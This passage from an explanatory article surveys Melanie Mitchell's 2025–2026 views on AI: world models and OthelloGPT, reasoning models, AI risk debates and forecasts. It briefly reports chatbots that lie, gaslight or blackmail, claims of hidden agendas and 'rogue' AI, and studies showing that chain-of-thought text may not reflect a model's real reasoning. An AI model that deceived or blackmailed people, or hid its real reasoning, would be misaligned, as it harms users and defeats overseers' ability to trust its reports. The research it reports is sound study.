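But the group had already asked people for their rules in 2023, and later that year it noted cases in which GPT-4V described the right grid but gave the wrong rule. Mitchell's December 2024 post named explanations as a test months before the results appeared. The group did become less confident in its own benchmark. It had expected the variety of ConceptARC's puzzles to prevent shortcuts, which proved too optimistic. On the Horizontal and Vertical puzzles, for example, o3 got 70% of the grids right, yet 45% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations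 were unintended.

The charge is fairer for GPT-4. In 2023, the group treated GPT-4's low accuracy as evidence that it lacked the relevant abstractions, without grading its rules, but two years later it did not accept high accuracy as enough to show that o3 had them. The image results suggest that the earlier inference was also unreliable, since a model can recognize a concept and still get most of the grids wrong. The group also hasn't specified what share of intended rules would count as humanlike. The obvious benchmark is the 91% it found among people's correct answers with classifiable rules, compared with 73% for o3.

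## Mitchell's wider views on understanding, forecasts and risk, 2025 and 2026

Mitchell's puzzle studies assess a model by its answers and the rules it states. In February 2025, between her post on o3 and the ConceptARC retest, she published a two-part newsletter post about what a language model might have learned internally that lets it produce such answers. In it, she describes an experiment that changed her mind.

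### World models and bags of heuristics

A world model is an internal representation of how things work that a system can use to predict and reason. Researchers define the term differently, and *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* draws four features from several of their definitions. A world model captures causes, is abstract or compressed, takes little work to use, and is relevant to what the system has to do.

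Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believes language models acquire a world model by learning to predict the next word. Others, such as Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, think the models succeed mainly by "approximate retrieval" from their training data. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense.

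Mitchell uses a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can answer. Her example is the solar system:

| Kind of model | Example | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | A list of memorized answers | Only the questions on the list |
| Map | A diagram of the planets | Which planet is closest to the Sun? |
| Orrery | A mechanical model with moving planets | Where will Mercury be relative to Earth tomorrow? |
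| Simulator | A program that computes gravity | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun had 5% more mass? |

Mitchell compares the way language models encode relationships between words to a map, and their ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery. She knew of little evidence that they have anything like a simulator, which people presumably use to understand everyday situations.

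In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) examines in detail the most cited evidence for world models, which comes from a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white tiles on an 8×8 board, and tiles that a player surrounds flip to that player's color. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues generated 20 million sequences of legal moves and trained a network called OthelloGPT to continue them. The network received only move labels, such as E3 or C5, and no information about a board or players. It became almost perfect at producing legal moves.

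The researchers trained probes to find out whether OthelloGPT kept track of the board. A probe is a separate, simple program that receives the network's internal activity as a list of numbers and predicts whether a given square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only combine the numbers in a weighted sum, did poorly, but more powerful nonlinear probes were right about 98% of the time.

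Mitchell was not impressed, because a powerful nonlinear probe could learn to reconstruct the board from a compressed list of the moves, even if the network had stored nothing else.

Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, then found that linear probes work after all if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", defined relative to the player who has just moved. Their accuracy rose to 99.5%. Since a linear probe is too simple to reconstruct the board, the network itself must have encoded it. Nanda and collaborators also altered the activity that encoded the board, and OthelloGPT's predictions of legal moves changed accordingly. Mitchell wrote that the linear probes made her "rethink" her position. She and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the finding.

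In mid-2024, students in a training program that Nanda had created looked more closely at how OthelloGPT encodes the board. They found many small, local rules. One, for example, marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already have tiles. Individual rules are sometimes wrong, and some contradict each other, but together they almost always produce the right board. The students called this a "bag of heuristics" and conjectured that OthelloGPT has no short, general procedure for working out the board.

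A large enough bag of heuristics could look like a world model until the system encounters something sufficiently new. Mitchell suspects that language models partly work this way, on a much larger scale, though she acknowledges that they are far less brittle than earlier neural networks. She thinks people also use heuristics, but guesses that their limited memory, speed and energy force them to form more general models too. She concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in language models.

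That was a reasonable conclusion, but the Othello work doesn't much support the opposite one either. OthelloGPT is a small network trained on one game. Its encoding of the board affects the network's behavior and is relevant to the task, which are two of Mitchell's four features. Mitchell's example of what it lacks is the ability to adapt to a 10×10 board. But OthelloGPT has no labels for the extra squares, so it would fail that test however well it understood the game.

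### Reasoning models and the right answer for the right reason

Mitchell discussed reasoning models in *Artificial intelligence learns to reason*, a column in *Science* in March 2025. The blog post *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025) quotes it at length. She noted that a reasoning model's chains of thought can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that the system may produce several chains and use another model to choose the best. She called the results on math, science and coding benchmarks "undeniably impressive".

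Mitchell wrote that the robustness of reasoning models was "largely untested", especially on problems without clear answers or well-defined steps, which may include most real-world problems. She also pointed out that human reasoning is a mixture of memorized steps, rules of thumb, analogies and occasionally strict deduction. Her October 2024 question, whether models reason or rely on memorized patterns, is harder to answer with a yes or no because people do both.

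In 2026 Mitchell summarized for Quanta Magazine what researchers knew about AI reasoning. She said that it makes models more accurate, that the text of the chain of thought does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of the text isn't useful and can be removed.

The last two points rest on several experiments described in the article. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In 2025, Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones without hurting its performance on a formal reasoning task. A team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some openly available reasoning models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to math problems.

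These experiments show that a chain of thought can help without being a true account of how the model reached its answer. The words can still matter, since 40% to 70% of the steps had a noticeable effect by the last team's figures. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the work on the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their raw chains of thought.

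If the written steps are unreliable, users need another way to tell whether to trust an answer. Mitchell often uses the example of a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was highly accurate, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because photographs of malignant lesions in its training data often did. A doctor who relied on its test score would not have known that it might miss a cancer photographed without a ruler.

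The danger is smaller when people can check each answer. Mitchell compared reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which is useful even though nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it relies on. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid regardless of how a model found it. With a diagnosis or a prediction, the user may not discover a mistake until it has done harm, so it matters much more whether the system's method will work on new cases.

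Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta that it was more productive to talk about what the models can do. He also dismissed a group of critical papers from 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Apple researchers, had reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on some puzzles. Bubeck said these results were wrong because of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. His reply does not address Mitchell's ConceptARC study or her points about chains of thought.

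But the age of the models is a problem for her work too. The ConceptARC retest used models from 2025, and the newest OpenAI model in *PotARCin* is GPT-5.4. Every researcher Quanta interviewed accepted that negative findings might not apply to the latest systems.

Mitchell responds to these uncertainties by calling for better experiments. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast with the mathematician Steven Strogatz, she told the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse had been reading people's faces. Mitchell described a similar test of an AI system that was good at answering questions about scientific diagrams. When researchers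 withheld the diagrams, it could still do the task, apparently because the wording of the questions gave away the answers.

She has drawn up six principles for testing AI systems, mostly adapted from research on babies and animals:

- Watch for the tendency to see human qualities in a system that speaks fluently.
- Be skeptical of hypotheses, including your own, and run control experiments.
- Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust.
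- Investigate how the system gets its results.
- Distinguish performance from competence.
- Study failures and publish negative results.

At least five of Mitchell's talks between May and September 2026 were about these principles, according to the list on her website. Her other autumn talks included one at Berkeley in September on how AI researchers and cognitive scientists think about intelligence, and one in October on metaphors in science communication.

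### Risk and forecasts

Mitchell's doubts about AI forecasts are much older than ChatGPT. In a November 2018 essay in the *New York Times*, she wrote that she had seen earlier predictions of imminent human-level AI fail and was "certain" that the latest would too. The title of a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Melanie Miller says as someone who has worked in A.I. for decades* (2018), quotes the sentence but gets her surname wrong. A year later, she published another essay in the *Times* titled *We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'*

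On June 22, 2023, Mitchell publicly debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto. She and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued against Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who supported the resolution (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported it, according to the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% had changed their opinions by the end.

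She returned to the subject in September 2025 with *Magical Thinking on AI*, a response to columns in which Thomas Friedman of the *New York Times* warned of approaching superintelligence and called for the United States and China to regulate AI together. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, Mitchell objected that his examples, such as an AI that taught itself a new language and chatbots with hidden agendas, had ordinary explanations in the systems' training data. She favored regulation led by people and based on facts.

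She accepts that chatbots behave badly. Two months earlier she had written a *Science* column about why they lie, which she introduced in her newsletter under the heading "Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing". She disagrees with Friedman about the cause. However, a chatbot that deceives people because it has learned from human text can do as much damage as one with its own agenda.

Mitchell's longest recent statement on these questions is *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay published in The Yale Review in June 2026. Its subtitle, *The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs*, is more alarming than the essay itself. The journal chose the subtitle, as Mitchell explained in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*. She had suggested the title *The Nature of AI's Intelligence*.

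"Jagged intelligence" means that a system does very well on some problems and fails unexpectedly on similar ones. People who are good at one task are often good at related tasks, but Mitchell argues that this isn't true of AI. She therefore distrusts forecasts that start from benchmark scores. She also warns that AI systems may use shortcuts or may have seen the test questions in training, and she points out that the designers of tests for people, such as the bar exam, assume that the candidate hasn't memorized much of the internet.

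Her other objection is that a job is more than a set of tasks. In 2016 the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing all of a software engineer's work, and Mitchell is similarly skeptical of this prediction.

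The radiology example is good evidence that success on a benchmark doesn't lead directly to lost jobs. It is weaker evidence against forecasts of what AI will be able to do, since Mitchell agrees that AI can beat doctors on tests of reading medical images. She also claims in the essay that benchmark scores rarely predict real-world ability, but she supports this with examples and arguments rather than a systematic comparison.

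Much of the essay's evidence is old for mid-2026. The skin-lesion study dates from 2018, and the coding test that suggested memorization used GPT-4, released in 2023. The essay dates the Apple study of math problems with irrelevant remarks to 2025, but Mirzadeh and colleagues first published it in October 2024. The newest models they tested were OpenAI's first reasoning models. These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often the models of 2026 fail in the same ways.

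Mitchell also discusses in the essay the idea that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects on society will be large but gradual, and a related proposal to think of language models as cultural and social technologies, like the printing press or the library. She presents both as other people's views but seems sympathetic to them, and her closing sentence refers to "all 'normal' but transformative technologies". She notes that people who picture AI as an agent that might "go 'rogue'" will want stricter regulation than people who picture it as a tool. But she does not argue that an AI system could never go rogue, so she leaves open the question she debated in 2023.

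In the posts, essay and interviews from 2025 and 2026, Mitchell gives no probability of an AI catastrophe and no date for human-level AI, and she doesn't retract the position she took in the Munk Debate. The clearest changes of mind she describes are about what the technology can do. She reassessed OthelloGPT, and when Strogatz asked what had surprised her most in recent years, she said she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI this far.

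### The evidence from 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against a skeptical view of AI. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Strogatz told Mitchell that the proof combined two areas of mathematics in a way people had rarely tried.

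He also reminded her that in their previous interview, about five years earlier, she had said that AI systems couldn't transfer their brilliance to anything outside their training. She replied that she had been talking about a program built to play one video game. She said language models have been "trained on everything", at least in a field like mathematics, so she no longer knew how to apply the idea of transfer to them.

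This is a real retreat from the older claim, and it creates a difficulty for her position. If training covers everything, a critic can attribute any success to it, which makes the claim that models fail on unfamiliar problems almost impossible to test. Using an open problem partly avoids this difficulty, because the training data may have contained every idea the proof needed but not the proof itself. The result is therefore strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat solutions they have seen, and somewhat weaker evidence against Kambhampati's idea that they piece answers together from approximate matches.

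Mitchell accepted that combining two unexpected ideas in this way is creative, but she wanted to know how many wrong paths the model had followed and how it recognized the right one. She recalled a program from decades ago by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that generated hundreds of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and needed a person to pick out the good ones. The OpenAI model, however, produced a finished proof, which limits the comparison. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons "like a human would" and that anyone can read its chain of thought. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, so readers can't tell from it how the model worked.

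The proof is also little evidence for or against Mitchell's views on work. She thinks AI could change mathematicians' jobs considerably, but she doubts that solving all of Erdős's problems would threaten the average person's job. She pointed out that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and that this did not lead to similar success in other fields. An important similarity between mathematics and chess is that a computer can often check the result, which makes training easier. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while OpenAI describes the model that solved the unit distance problem as general-purpose.

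She was less sure about AI research. Her son, a PhD student in machine learning, worries that AI will soon do all the research in the field and improve itself. Mitchell said she would be worried too if she were starting out today, though she didn't know whether she would expect that outcome.

Her claim that AI's abilities are jagged has better support from recent models. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through their five tests twice. It passed all five on 185 of the 400 public tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 in both. The researchers then took 20 tasks that it had passed, leaving out very simple ones, and tested each rule ten more times with new examples. On average, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests 70% of the time. These results show that the model is inconsistent but, without comparable figures for people, not that it is less consistent than a person.

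ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models well, so ARC Prize has released two harder successors, ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3. High scores on those benchmarks would weaken the claim that AI cannot cope with unfamiliar puzzles, but would not show whether a model had used the intended concept.
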